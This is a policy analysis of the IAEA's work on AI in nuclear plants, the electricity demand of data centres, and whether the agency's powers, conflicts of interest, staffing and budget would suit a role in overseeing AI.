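Independent layers are also the most promising way to make AI acceptable. Engineers can put a simple conventional device between the model and the plant to block any output outside a safe range, so that safety depends on the device instead of the model. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* supports this approach. In RegLab, regulators, operators and technology companies work through an invented case together. The first round covered AI that monitors live plant data for anomalies.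 Participants concluded that even a model that can explain its output is not enough where the safety implications are high, and that defence in depth remains the foundation. They also wanted standards for verifying AI, which shows that the subject was still unsettled when the report came out. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) dates the report to April 2026.

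### A model that predicts pump failure

In a hypothetical plant with 40 pumps, a model uses vibration, bearing temperature and motor current each week to estimate whether each pump will fail within a month, producing 2,080 estimates a year. If 1 per cent are false alarms, technicians carry out about 21 needless inspections a year. Engineers have days to check each warning, and if the model misses a failing pump, the plant still has its ordinary vibration alarms and standby pumps. A modest trial might therefore be enough to justify using the model.

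The risk grows if the operator relies on the predictions to cut scheduled maintenance. The three regulators describe a similar case, in which AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine. Poorer upkeep makes the turbine trip more often, and the reactor trips with it. The protection system then has to act more often than it should, which makes the reactor less safe even though the model has no connection to it.

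Suppose a model of this kind monitors a reactor's four main coolant pumps and is allowed to trip the reactor if it predicts that a pump is about to fail. It makes one estimate per pump every second, or about 126 million a year for all four.

| | Maintenance advice | Authority to trip the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates a year | 2,080 | About 126 million |
| Assumed rate of false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
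| False alarms a year | About 21 | About 126 |
| Cost of a false alarm | An inspection | A reactor shutdown |
| Time for a person to check | Days | Little or none |

The second model is far worse for the plant, even though it is 10,000 times less prone to false alarms. Readings taken a second apart are similar, so the false alarms would cluster and cause fewer than 126 shutdowns. Even a few shutdowns would be costly and strain equipment needlessly.

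Missed failures are harder to measure because testers have too few real cases, as with secret removals of fuel. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model misses no more than 1 pump failure in 10,000, they would have to test it on about 30,000 independent failures without a miss, and they would have to simulate almost all of them.

If sensors that used to serve only maintenance start feeding a safety function, the IAEA advises the operator to reassess their safety classification. The operator should also explain to the regulator whether the model is frozen, how it reacts when data stops arriving, and who decides that it needs retraining. A change that affects safety needs the regulator's approval. For the maintenance model, the agency recommends talking to the regulator even if the plant's licence is unaffected.

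A designer can avoid many of these problems by limiting what the model may do. If a conventional circuit trips the reactor whenever coolant flow falls below a fixed limit, and the model cannot block it, a missed prediction leaves the reactor as well protected as before. The remaining problem is that the model can still cause false trips, and it adds little safety to make up for them. It is probably better to have the model warn the operators instead of tripping the reactor. This fits the regulators' general advice to use the simplest technology suitable for the task, which may not be AI.

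Warnings work only if operators keep checking them, and operators who have seen a hundred correct ones may stop. The IAEA points out that a person who accepts every recommendation is no longer a backstop. The agency also describes a gradual route to autonomy, in which a model starts by making recommendations alongside normal operations and is given more authority as it performs well. This is sensible for routine tasks, but a good record is weaker evidence for a trip function, because a year of good advice in normal operation reveals little about how the model would perform in the rare failures for which the trip exists.

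### What the agency has issued

The agency's guidance on AI in nuclear plants began with the 2022 volume that followed its technical meeting. Seuaciuc-Osorio and colleagues, summarizing the volume's chapter on nuclear power, warned that regulators' traditional methods of assurance might not apply to AI, and that AI moves much faster than regulation. They called for high-level safety principles, guidance and standards. According to Brown, the chapter also proposes research projects and publications on safety or security. The agency has since followed much of this advice.

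The September 2025 report is the IAEA's fullest publication on AI in nuclear plants. It came out of the International Network on Innovation to Support Operating Nuclear Power Plants (ISOP), through which the agency brings together operators, regulators, researchers and suppliers. Operators can use the report as a list of questions, including why a problem needs AI, what could go wrong and whether there is a backup. For regulators, it recommends a graded approach, with stricter requirements where failure would do more harm.

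However, the agency left the safety and security of AI out of the report's scope and reserved them for a separate publication. The report does discuss backup systems, limits on a model's actions and the isolation of AI from safety-critical equipment, but only as considerations for designers, with no threshold that a regulator could enforce. The agency also says that these considerations are the opinions of experts, not a consensus of the member states.

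The IAEA scheduled its *Technical Meeting on Safety Considerations in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* for November 2025 in Daejeon, South Korea, with a focus on human factors and on instrumentation and control. SNETP listed the application of existing IAEA safety standards to advanced technologies among the topics for the September 2026 workshop on fuel cycle facilities. The agency may be finding out how far its current standards apply before it writes new ones. The IAEA's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*, planned for Vienna from 30 November to 4 December 2026, involves ISOP's working group on AI.

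One of the IAEA's coordinated research projects deals with computer security. In these projects, institutes from several countries study a common problem under the agency's direction. Participants are to develop ways to find weaknesses in AI applications and protect them, create security tests that use AI, and prepare training, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. Research organisations had until 30 November 2025 to submit proposals, so the project is unlikely to have produced many results yet.

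Someone who alters a model's training data could cause it to treat a real fault as normal, possibly without ever breaking into the plant. Fuming Jiang, who directs the agency's Office of Safety and Security Coordination, has acknowledged the cyber risk to plants, and NDTV reports that hackers have already attacked some. Small modular reactors could be more exposed because they rely more on automation and network connections.

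The agency has also designated a centre at Purdue University in the United States as its first collaborating centre on AI for nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the five-year agreement includes a "benchmarking hub" to coordinate tests and manage their data. The hub could, for example, give every supplier of models that predict pump failures the same records and compare the results. Hany Abdel-Khalik, a nuclear engineer at the centre, argues that the industry cannot realise the potential of AI without reliable ways to quantify its performance. The agency's guidance does not provide them.

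Fairly few people are involved in this work. Abdel-Khalik is also an author of the summary of the 2022 chapter, and he directed the March 2025 workshop in Italy with IAEA staff. ICTP listed a specialist from Canada's regulator among the workshop's lecturers.

### What force the guidance has

The IAEA's safety standards carry more weight than its technical reports. They consist of fundamental principles, requirements and recommendations, and the agency describes them as a global reference for protecting people from radiation. They bind the agency in its own operations, and they bind states in projects the agency assists, but generally not otherwise. Governments often write parts of them into national rules, which operators must then obey as national law.

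In its account of nuclear safety work in 2024, the IAEA reported publishing eight detailed safety guides and preparing a long-term plan for its standards that takes new technologies into account. A future standard on AI would reach plants through national regulators, each of which could adopt, change or disregard it.

The more detailed engineering standards for instrumentation and control come largely from other bodies. *Nuclear facilities* (2023), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), surveys uses of AI in these systems. According to the British edition, published by BSI, it also proposes a structure for a series of standards on nuclear AI and a working group to coordinate them.

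The agency also sends teams to review national regulators, but only at a government's request. One such team spent 12 days in China. Its 24 members included 20 regulatory experts from 17 countries and only four agency staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. The agency commended China for using AI to improve oversight and decision-making, as reported in The Times Kuwait's *IAEA praises China's use of AI in strengthening nuclear safety*. The praise was for the authorities' use of AI in their own work and did not amount to approval of any AI system in a reactor. A review team can recommend changes but cannot order them.

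Governments have kept regulatory decisions national even when they wanted closer cooperation. NucNet's *IAEA leads drive for increased regulatory harmonisation* (2022) covers a meeting on advanced reactors at which participants saw value in an international review of generic designs before national licensing, provided that it did not compromise national sovereignty. Regulators could treat an AI inspection tool similarly, sharing one technical assessment while each country makes its own decision. The agency would be a natural host for that assessment, but its opinion would still be advice. Its binding inspection rights under safeguards agreements do not cover the quality of a plant's software.

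### The Canadian, British and American principles

The IAEA took up the subject early and called for principles, but national regulators wrote them. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators began a joint project in 2023, with their own staff as the principal authors, and published the principles in September 2024. A year later the IAEA cited their work as an example of how regulators were preparing for AI. The regulators' list of relevant standards includes IAEA publications only under cyber security. The other entries are national rules and standards from engineering bodies.

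The agency has had some influence on regulators. A study on the Office for Nuclear Regulation's website about how to characterise AI includes the 2022 IAEA volume in its overview of standards and reports, along with several documents from outside the nuclear field.

The joint principles do not bind anyone either. The three regulators stated that the principles are neither requirements nor guidance, and that one regulator's acceptance of an AI system would not oblige the others to accept it. They thought agreed standards for nuclear AI were unlikely in the near future and recommended starting from existing standards. For example, an operator who wanted an AI adviser in the control room would collect the standards for control rooms, software and the classification of safety systems, identify where they do not fit AI, and add protections to cover the gaps.

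Each regulator has also worked on AI in its own country. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted an AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 and runs public workshops on AI. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency held a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which participants took two imaginary AI proposals through mock safety assessments. The resulting advice was to introduce AI in phases and to compare its benefits with those of existing technology.

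Regulators now do much of their joint work through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Its RegLab project has support from regulators in Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, and from a research institute in South Korea. The IAEA's ISOP network helped with a 2024 pilot and cooperates in the current project. About 30 people attended the first workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to the NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. The following January, 67 people from 45 organisations discussed a new platform for AI research and education, described in the NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project*. The NEA says regulators from 15 countries met in March 2026 to compare AI tools for their own office work, such as summarising documents and searching regulations.

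The regulators led the work on safety principles, and the agency mainly brought people together. That can still be valuable because the IAEA has many more members than the Nuclear Energy Agency. They include China and many countries that are only planning their first reactor, and these countries' regulators have less opportunity to shape the principles elsewhere.

### From a licensed plant to a frontier model

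Parts of this guidance would suit AI in general, and a developer could write a safety case based on them without knowing anything about reactors. A regulator of frontier AI could also grade systems by how autonomous they are and how much harm a failure would cause. It could require the developer to prove that a system is safe, ask what happens when the system fails, and refuse to count an inattentive supervisor as a protection.

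A nuclear regulator, however, approves a particular use of a model. Suppose a plant buys one large language model for two tasks. Searching old work orders needs little scrutiny, but drafting emergency procedures needs a great deal, because a mistake could harm the reactor. The regulator could therefore approve the model for the first task and reject it for the second. It would have no reason to check whether the model can help someone break into a bank's computers, so neither decision would show whether it can.

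The protections also depend on a fixed setting. Plant engineers know which signals the model receives, can restrict its outputs and can keep an independent backup. They can also shut the reactor down. The core stays hot and needs cooling, but they have planned for that. A frontier model, by contrast, serves millions of people for purposes its developer never listed. The developer can add filters and watch for misuse, but it cannot shut down copies others have downloaded.

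A nuclear regulator has legal authority over the plant operator but not over the company that supplies its AI model. Because the operator needs a licence, the regulator can refuse a model if the operator cannot show how it was trained and tested. The operator may then press the supplier for evidence. This is already difficult with large language models, because plants can rarely train their own, and the IAEA notes that using models trained by others makes the training data less visible. A large AI company might cooperate, but it has no nuclear licence to lose and might decide that nuclear customers are too few to justify the trouble. The IAEA is even further removed from the supplier, since its role is to advise the regulator.

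The agency's guidance on AI in nuclear plants could lead to it overseeing AI in general only if states decided which models need a licence, imposed duties on their developers and gave the agency a role in checking them. Almost none of that follows from guidance on pumps and control rooms, so the plant work fits much better with the view that the agency's role is limited to nuclear matters.

The guidance could spread more easily to other industries that run licensed installations. Chemical plants and railways also have fixed uses for AI, operators who answer to a regulator, and procedures for stopping safely. Their regulators could adopt the four-region chart with few changes and without the IAEA's permission or help.

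## Data-centre electricity and what it gives the agency

AI companies are also customers of the nuclear industry, because their data centres need electricity. The IAEA encourages this trade, which has brought it into direct contact with technology companies that its safeguards inspectors have no reason to visit. Supporters of a larger role for the agency might hope that this contact gives it some influence over AI, while sceptics might expect the companies to gain influence over the agency instead.

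### The symposium of December 2025

The IAEA's flyer for the December 2025 symposium in Vienna listed four aims: to explore how nuclear power and AI could help each other, to bring the two industries together, to promote the safe and secure use of AI in nuclear work, and to strengthen the agency's support for member states and for "emerging end-users" of nuclear energy, such as the AI industry. The flyer mentions oversight only of advanced nuclear technologies, and checking AI companies or their models was not on the agenda.

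Representatives of 252 organisations registered for the IAEA's symposium on AI and nuclear energy, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Only 13 were AI and technology companies, compared with 29 regulatory bodies, 28 universities, 25 nuclear suppliers and 23 nuclear operators. The agency's announcement, republished by Energy Jobline as *IAEA Hosts First International Symposium on AI and Nuclear Energy*, names Google and Oracle among the technology firms. It does not mention OpenAI, which had suggested the IAEA as a model for AI regulation in 2023, so it is unclear whether OpenAI took part.

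Grossi described the link between the two industries as a "structural alliance" and called it "Atoms for Algorithms", an echo of Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". He argued that only nuclear energy combines low emissions, constant supply, high power density, grid stability and room to grow. A month earlier he had made a more modest case to business leaders at an Asia-Pacific summit, saying that nuclear power could complement renewables and that every clean energy source was needed (Sakshi Post, *Nuclear energy can meet surging energy demand from AI*).

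Manuel Greisinger of Google called nuclear energy "an essential, non-negotiable component of our future fuel mix", Balkan Green Energy News reported. Large technology companies pledged to support tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and the head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, welcomed the pledge.

The agency had hoped the symposium would develop recommendations for a framework of cooperation between the AI and nuclear sectors. Accounts of the event describe one signed arrangement, with a start-up, but no agreed framework. The AI meetings the agency scheduled for late 2026 deal with plant operations and fuel cycle facilities.

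Non-government experts from the United States and China met in Vienna the day after the symposium. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy organised the meeting and published the chair's summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026). The experts welcomed the symposium but said it had not covered safeguards. Grossi had mentioned in his speech that AI helps to analyse surveillance footage and satellite images, so they probably meant that nobody had discussed safeguards in depth. They recommended studying the safeguards and security aspects of AI in nuclear applications. They also wanted the IAEA to assess reactor designs before China or the United States exported them.

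### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity demand in 2024, and that share could double by 2030, according to International Energy Agency figures that the IAEA, a separate organisation, cited at the symposium. Grossi told the Asia-Pacific summit that the share was growing by more than 10 per cent a year, which is consistent with doubling in six years, or about 12 per cent a year. The figures cover all data centres, including those that store email or stream films, so AI uses only part of this electricity.

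Forecasts of this kind have been unreliable. In its advance notice of the symposium, the IAEA still quoted an older International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 460 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022 and could exceed 1,000 TWh by 2026. If the world used roughly 30,000 TWh in 2024, data centres' 1.5 per cent share was about 450 TWh. On these figures, their consumption hardly changed between 2022 and 2024 and would have to more than double by 2026 to reach 1,000 TWh. The two estimates may not count the same facilities, but the older forecast looks too high, which is a reason for caution about the forecast for 2030.

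Reactors already produce far more electricity than data centres use. Hunt (2026), in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*, puts nuclear power's share of world generation at 8.7 per cent in 2024, nearly six times the data centres' share of demand. It fell to 8.4 per cent in 2025 because total generation grew faster than nuclear output. But other customers already use this electricity, so a data centre that buys it adds nothing to the supply.

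A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 90 per cent of full output produces about 7.9 TWh a year. If data-centre demand rose from 450 to 900 TWh by 2030, meeting the increase from new reactors alone would take 57 of that size, or 57 gigawatts (GW) of capacity. Reactors under construction worldwide total 82 GW, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Data centres would therefore need more than two-thirds of that capacity, and builders would have to finish it within about four years.

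### What "more than triple" assumes

In September 2026, the IAEA raised its nuclear capacity projections for the sixth year in a row and extended them to 2060 for the first time.

| Projection | End of 2025 | 2050 | 2060 | Growth by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High case | 377 GW | 1,045 GW | 1,284 GW | 3.4 times |
| Low case | 377 GW | 641 GW | 696 GW | 1.8 times |

Nuclear capacity more than triples only in the high case, which assumes that governments act on their stated intentions to expand nuclear power. It would also need about 70 per cent of today's capacity to still be running in 2060. The low case assumes that present trends continue, with few changes in law and policy, and almost two-thirds of today's reactors retire.

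Other forecasts suggest that the low case is closer to what existing policies would deliver. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power is making a comeback, says IEA* describes an International Energy Agency scenario based on such policies, in which capacity rises from 420 GW in 2024 to 728 GW in 2050. The two agencies evidently count capacity differently, since their starting figures differ, but in both this scenario and the IAEA's low case, capacity reaches about 1.7 times its starting level by 2050. The World Nuclear Association estimates that tripling capacity by 2050 would eventually require building around six times as fast as the industry does now.

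When Grossi presented the agency's annual report to the UN General Assembly in October 2026, he said he expected growth because of electrification, AI data centres and technology companies' demand for reliable, carbon-free power. The agency, as quoted by Hunt, attributed its latest upward revision to energy security, disrupted oil and gas supplies and renewed interest from development banks. AI is therefore one cause among several, and it is unclear how much of the projected capacity is meant for data centres.

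Grossi also said in October that reactors produced 10 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. A month earlier, the agency had put the share at 8.4 per cent. The difference is small and may only be the result of rounding up, but the higher figure makes the industry look larger.

### Contracts and running reactors

Grossi told the Asia-Pacific summit that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were signing power purchase agreements and exploring other ways to use nuclear energy for their data centres. A power purchase agreement is a contract to buy electricity, usually for many years. It may cover a reactor that already supplies the grid, a closed one that its owner hopes to restart, or one that nobody has built yet. The number of agreements therefore does not show how many data centres run on nuclear power today.

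If a technology company buys half the output of an existing reactor through the grid, the reactor runs as before. The data centre draws the same mixture of electricity as its neighbours, and the reactor's former customers have to find another supplier. The contract may, however, keep an unprofitable plant open or help its owner pay for a longer operating life. Strictly speaking, a reactor runs for a data centre only if the two are directly connected or the owner would not run it without that customer.

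Small modular reactors would often be of this second kind. The IAEA defines them as reactors of up to 300 megawatts, and Grossi recommended them at the symposium because a company could add one at a time as its computing cluster grew. They could also be built near the data centre, which would reduce its dependence on a crowded grid. But Hunt reports that only the first few are online or under construction. The IAEA's high case includes 284 GW of them by 2060, but companies want electricity now.

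Over the next few years, most nuclear electricity for data centres will therefore probably come from existing reactors. Grossi's speeches and the symposium's publicity name the buyers but do not identify any reactor that already runs for AI in the stricter sense.

### The arrangement with Atomic Canyon

Grossi signed one agreement with an AI company during the symposium, with Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up that makes search software for nuclear documents. The company trained its first product, Neutron, on millions of pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2024 it announced a project with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train a model on nuclear terminology.

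Nuclear Engineering International reports that the arrangement lets the company use unclassified IAEA information, including the agency's publications, to refine its models. States' confidential safeguards declarations should therefore be excluded. Much of the agency's published material is open to any reader, so the company may gain most from having it in bulk and in a form suited to training.

In return, the agency should get better access to its own documents and wider distribution of AI tools trained on them. For instance, a regulator in a country planning its first reactor might ask such a tool which safety standards apply to a cooling system and get the relevant passages. Nuclear Engineering International doesn't mention payment in either direction, or any right for the agency to examine the company's models. An overseer would need that right.

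Working with Atomic Canyon also teaches the agency little about frontier AI. The company adapts models to one field, and the agency's role is to supply data and later use the product. Staff may learn how well a search tool handles nuclear documents, much as the safeguards department learns how well its software handles its own records.

Officials from the US Departments of State and Energy attended the signing of the agreement, and Nuclear Engineering International presents it as a way to speed up deployment of advanced American nuclear technology, as President Trump had ordered. The agency may see it simply as a way to make its publications easier to find. An AI overseer that needed China's trust would want to avoid agreements that look like support for one country's industry.

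### Whether supplying power gives a hold on AI

A large AI cluster cannot run without electricity, but a worked example shows that the IAEA would have little control over AI through the power supply.

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor runs at 90 per cent of full output, averaged over the year, and all its electricity goes to one data centre. Each chip there needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The reactor could then supply

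1,000,000 kW × 0.9 ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 640,000 chips.

The result depends on the assumed power per chip. The same reactor could run 900,000 chips if each draws 1 kilowatt, but only 450,000 if each draws 2 kilowatts.

If the reactor is under safeguards, inspectors can count its fuel and compare it with the reactor's operating history, since a reactor uses up more of its uranium the longer it runs. They cannot tell from this how the customer used the electricity, because the fuel burns in the same way whether the customer streams films or trains a frontier model at the same power.

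Inspectors would have no right to enter the data centre, and newer techniques would not give them more information about it. The American and Chinese experts who met after the symposium heard about neutrino detectors, which might one day confirm that a reactor is running or has shut down, but neutrinos carry no information about where the electricity goes.

The United States and China, which hold most of the world's computing power, are nuclear-weapon states, where safeguards cover only selected facilities. The IAEA may therefore never inspect a reactor that supplies an American AI company or account for its fuel. The experts recommended that both countries offer their advanced and small modular reactors for safeguards, which would close part of this gap for reactors but would not give the agency oversight of AI.

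Electricity data has some value for verification. If a company declared 200,000 chips of the assumed type but its site drew 900 megawatts all year, an inspector could ask what the rest of the power was for. To make this check, an overseer would need access to the site's electricity meter, whether the power came from a reactor, gas or solar.

The reactor's owner can stop selling power, and the national regulator can order a shutdown for safety reasons, but the IAEA can do neither. Even from someone able to cut off the power, the threat would be weak, because customers have other sources. Reactors stop for refuelling and maintenance, and if the missing 10 per cent in the example were all downtime, the data centre would need another supply for about 36 days a year. A company that has arranged this supply could use it for longer during a dispute, at extra cost.

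The agency probably has more influence where a country is building its first reactor. About 30 such countries are developing nuclear programmes with its help, and Grossi expects new data centres in Asia, Latin America and Africa. A technology company that wanted nuclear power in one of these countries would benefit if the country had a good safeguards record and competent regulators, and the agency can help with both. The agency could also ask the company to choose reactor designs that are easy to inspect. Experts at the GCSP meeting, whose report was published in January, thought that designing reactors with safeguards in mind would make them easier to sell. The agency's influence over these projects could improve nuclear safeguards, but it would give the agency no say over the models in the data centre.

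### The conflict-of-interest objection

If the IAEA oversaw AI companies while also promoting nuclear power to them, it would have a reason to be lenient. If it found that the developer using the 640,000 chips had broken a rule, the proper response might be to stop the developer's training runs for six months. The reactor could then lose most of its only customer's demand, its owner might struggle to repay its loans, and investors might hesitate to build the next one. Agency staff who promote nuclear power would therefore have a reason to want a milder finding.

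The objection can also be made about AI as a whole. Grossi now cites AI data centres as a cause of nuclear growth, and some of that growth might disappear if governments agreed to slow the training of frontier models. The agency would therefore have an interest in the scale of AI development, which an overseer might have to restrict.

The symposium is some evidence of how close the relationship has become. Its organisers invited organisations to donate, with a "Symposium Donor" category for contributions above €10,000. Such sums are small for a large technology company and probably buy little beyond goodwill. It is unclear whether any AI company contributed. The prospect of selling electricity for decades is a more serious interest than these donations.

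The event was also promotional in tone. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on a talk by Rian Bahran, a US Department of Energy official, who envisaged AI designing reactors, speeding up their licensing and helping to run them. One of his slides put human intervention in normal operations at less than 5 per cent. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist in the audience, worried that small mistakes by AI systems could cascade into serious accidents. Bahran spoke for his own government rather than the agency, and Grossi said at the same event that AI still needs a human to check it. But a body that oversaw AI would have to be ready to contradict such claims in public, even when they came from a powerful member state.

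The usual reply is that the IAEA has long combined promotion with inspection and has still reported violations. In September 2026 Grossi reported that Syria's former government had been building a reactor configured to produce material usable in weapons. The inquiry had taken nearly two decades, but the breakthrough came when the agency worked with Syria's new government, which suggests that the old government's obstruction was the main reason it took so long. The agency also keeps in close contact with companies whose plants it inspects. The head of Rosatom spoke at the symposium's opening and met Grossi there.

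This record shows that the two tasks can coexist, but the nuclear industry has a reason to support nuclear safeguards that it would lack for AI oversight. Countries are more willing to sell reactors and fuel if they trust that the buyer will not make weapons, so strict safeguards help the nuclear trade. A lax inspection that let a state build a bomb would damage the whole industry. If an AI developer concealed a dangerous model, the public would have little reason to blame the power plant that supplied the developer's electricity. The nuclear industry would gain from the developer's growth and suffer little from poor oversight.

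National practice also supports separating promotion from regulation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought it too lenient, and in 1974 Congress split it, giving the regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The IAEA has not been split in this way, partly because its safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material, while national regulators decide whether a plant is safe enough to run. Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release would be closer to the regulatory work that Congress separated from promotion.

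If states gave AI oversight to the IAEA, they could reduce the conflict of interest by putting the oversight work in a department with its own budget, whose head reports directly to the Board of Governors. The Director General would still have a conflict, because he or she would both speak for "Atoms for Algorithms" and be responsible for findings against the companies in the alliance.

A new organisation modelled on the IAEA would have no reactors to promote, so it would avoid this conflict. But it could face a similar one if it offered access to AI models or computing power to attract members, because it would have to inspect the companies providing that access.

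## Staff, skills and money

The IAEA does not appear to have published a count of its machine-learning staff. Its *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) sorts professional staff by grade and nationality but not by skill, and the agency arranges its budget by programme. Papers, acknowledgements and recruitment schemes give a rough idea of how many of these specialists it has. The agency's finances are much better documented, and in 2026 it came close to running out of cash.

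### Traces of machine-learning staff

On 1 June 2025 the agency had 1,136 professional staff in regular posts, whose work ranges from cancer care to inspections. This number excludes support staff and anyone paid from voluntary contributions, so it may not include some AI specialists.

The safeguards department's Division of Information Management develops the tools for text, satellite images and particles. Its two papers on this work, which Schneeweiss and colleagues presented in 2023 and 2024, have six IAEA authors between them. One of the six, Stephane Baude, directs the division and may do little of the programming. A separate group that includes Maikael Thomas and Alex Pollack develops the software for reviewing camera footage, which brings the total to at least eight people.

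Five of the eight also appear in the IAEA's report on the January 2025 workshop. Baude co-wrote the report's introduction, and the other four helped plan the workshop. If the same people build the tools, write the papers and organise the department's main event on AI, the group is probably small. Author lists leave out specialists in other departments and people who maintain software without publishing. A reasonable guess is that at most a few dozen people work mainly on machine learning for safeguards.

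The department is trying to recruit more technical staff. In 2024 it launched the Safeguards TechTrack Programme, and it is seeking voluntary contributions to fund up to 20 junior posts. According to the IAEA, people of more than 100 nationalities had applied by mid-2025. The programme covers technical work in general, so only some of these posts would go to AI specialists.

### The budget and the unpaid contributions

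Member states pay for the regular budget through compulsory contributions. The agency relies on voluntary, or *extrabudgetary*, money for other work, and donors often give it for a particular purpose. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) gives the first three figures below, and an EU statement to the Board's budget committee (EU, 2026) gives the last.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
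| Regular budget for 2026 | €442.1 million |
| Share of it for nuclear verification, which is mostly safeguards | €171.4 million |
| Work planned for 2026 that the regular budget does not cover | €187.6 million |
| Regular contributions still unpaid, as of May 2026 | €124.2 million |

The 2026 budget is the same sum as in 2025, which diplomats call zero nominal growth. The Secretariat had asked for an increase of 3.8 per cent a year to keep up with prices. Member states refused, which cut €51 million from the proposal over two years. In its comments on the 2027 budget, the EU (2026) said that a series of such budgets amounted to cuts in real terms and could not continue without affecting the agency's work. It still supported the 2027 budget for the sake of consensus.

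The regular budget does not cover all of the verification work planned for 2026. Another €40.2 million of that work, not counting equipment and buildings, depends on voluntary contributions, which are unreliable. Voluntary cash contributions fell by 11.4 per cent in 2024, according to the IAEA's financial statements. That year the agency's spending on salaries and benefits rose by €50.5 million, partly because it had added posts that voluntary contributions pay for.

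Late payment is the more urgent problem. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that delayed contributions had caused a serious cash shortage, as the EU (2025) noted in its reply. By May 2026 unpaid contributions had reached an unprecedented level, about 28 per cent of a year's total. In June Grossi said the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the member states, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

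The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the regular budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* in The Korea Times, by John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two heads of the agency. Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing in September 2026. The only penalty for not paying is the loss of voting rights, which applies only to members more than two years in arrears. In October 2026, Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* reported that the United States was limiting its funding to two leading nonproliferation agencies, probably including the IAEA.

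The Secretariat has proposed a larger reserve, equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget. That would be about €37 million, less than a third of what members owed in May.

The shortage was already affecting staffing before the crisis of 2026. In June 2025, 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, because the agency had put off hiring to save money. Over those two years, 249 professionals left and 175 joined.

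### Skill on loan

The agency makes up for some of this with staff paid for by member states, some of whom come through the Member State Support Programmes. They include *cost-free experts*, who are experienced specialists, and *junior professional officers*, who are at the start of their careers. Sixteen states, including the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France, have agreements to send junior officers, and they paid for 57 over the two years to June 2025. The agency also had 280 consultants on its regular budget, each with a defined task and an end date.

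National laboratories contribute from their own sites, as Brookhaven and Sandia did with the first cask detectors. Inspectors also get much of their training at nuclear plants that member states open to them. In mid-2025, the department had more than 60 training tasks under way with support programmes.

For example, five states helped to pay for the January 2025 workshop on AI, and Germany and Russia supplied cost-free experts and junior officers to help with it. The department therefore got advice from outside specialists for far less than the cost of employing them, and could ask about methods that its own staff had never used.

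The drawback is that the agency may still be using the software after the person who understands it has left. If a cost-free expert trains a model on confidential footage and goes home two years later, someone else has to know when the model needs retraining. Donors also choose what to pay for, and a government may prefer to fund a new tool with its name on it rather than five years of maintenance. The regular budget then has to cover the maintenance.

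### If the lenders' own AI companies came under inspection

Several of the states that lend people to the IAEA are home to leading AI developers. If the agency inspected an American developer with a team of 12, six of them on loan from the US government, China would have reason to doubt a favourable report, even if those six were honest. If the report was unfavourable, the US government could call its people home and halve the team. Some of the experts might also hope to work for the company later.

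The IAEA already accepts help from states that it inspects, even on its methods. Evaluators need to estimate how long a state would take to produce material for a weapon. Specialists from the European Commission and 13 states, including Russia, the United States, Brazil and Germany, helped to define a model secret facility for this purpose, with standard processing times. The model applies to many states, and with so many contributors, no single government could easily skew it in its own favour.

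The agency can also send samples to laboratories outside the country where inspectors took them, because its laboratory network has members in 13 states. By contrast, most people who have trained or closely tested the largest AI models work in the United States, China or the United Kingdom, many of them at the companies that an overseer would inspect. Barring inspectors from examining developers in their own country would leave Chinese specialists to inspect American models, and vice versa. Each government might object to that more strongly than to a biased inspector.

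An overseer could reduce the problem by paying its inspectors from compulsory contributions and using people on loan only to build tools or train staff. The inspectors would then be independent of any one lender, but not of the largest contributors. If the United States and China together paid nearly half the budget, as they are supposed to at the IAEA, either could slow inspections by paying late. Carlson and Tilemann call the current delays in payment "bullying behaviour" that could unduly influence the agency's programmes. The overseer could charge AI developers fees instead, but it would then depend on the companies it inspects.

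### Hiring rules and pay

The agency has no general shortage of applicants. An average of 142 people applied for each professional vacancy it advertised in the two years to June 2025. It is unclear how many of them could have tested a frontier AI model.

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The IAEA largely follows the UN system's rules on salaries and benefits, so it cannot outbid a company for one person. It expects to spend €324.1 million from its regular budget on salaries and benefits in 2026. Even if all of this went to the 1,136 professionals and none to support staff, the average would be €285,000, including pensions, insurance and allowances. The true average must be well below that. Leading AI companies can offer an experienced researcher several times as much, often largely in shares.

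The agency has also started cutting some benefits to limit the cost of its retired staff's future health insurance. It owes €409 million for this insurance and has set nothing aside. The EU said it hoped the cuts would not make it harder to recruit and keep people.

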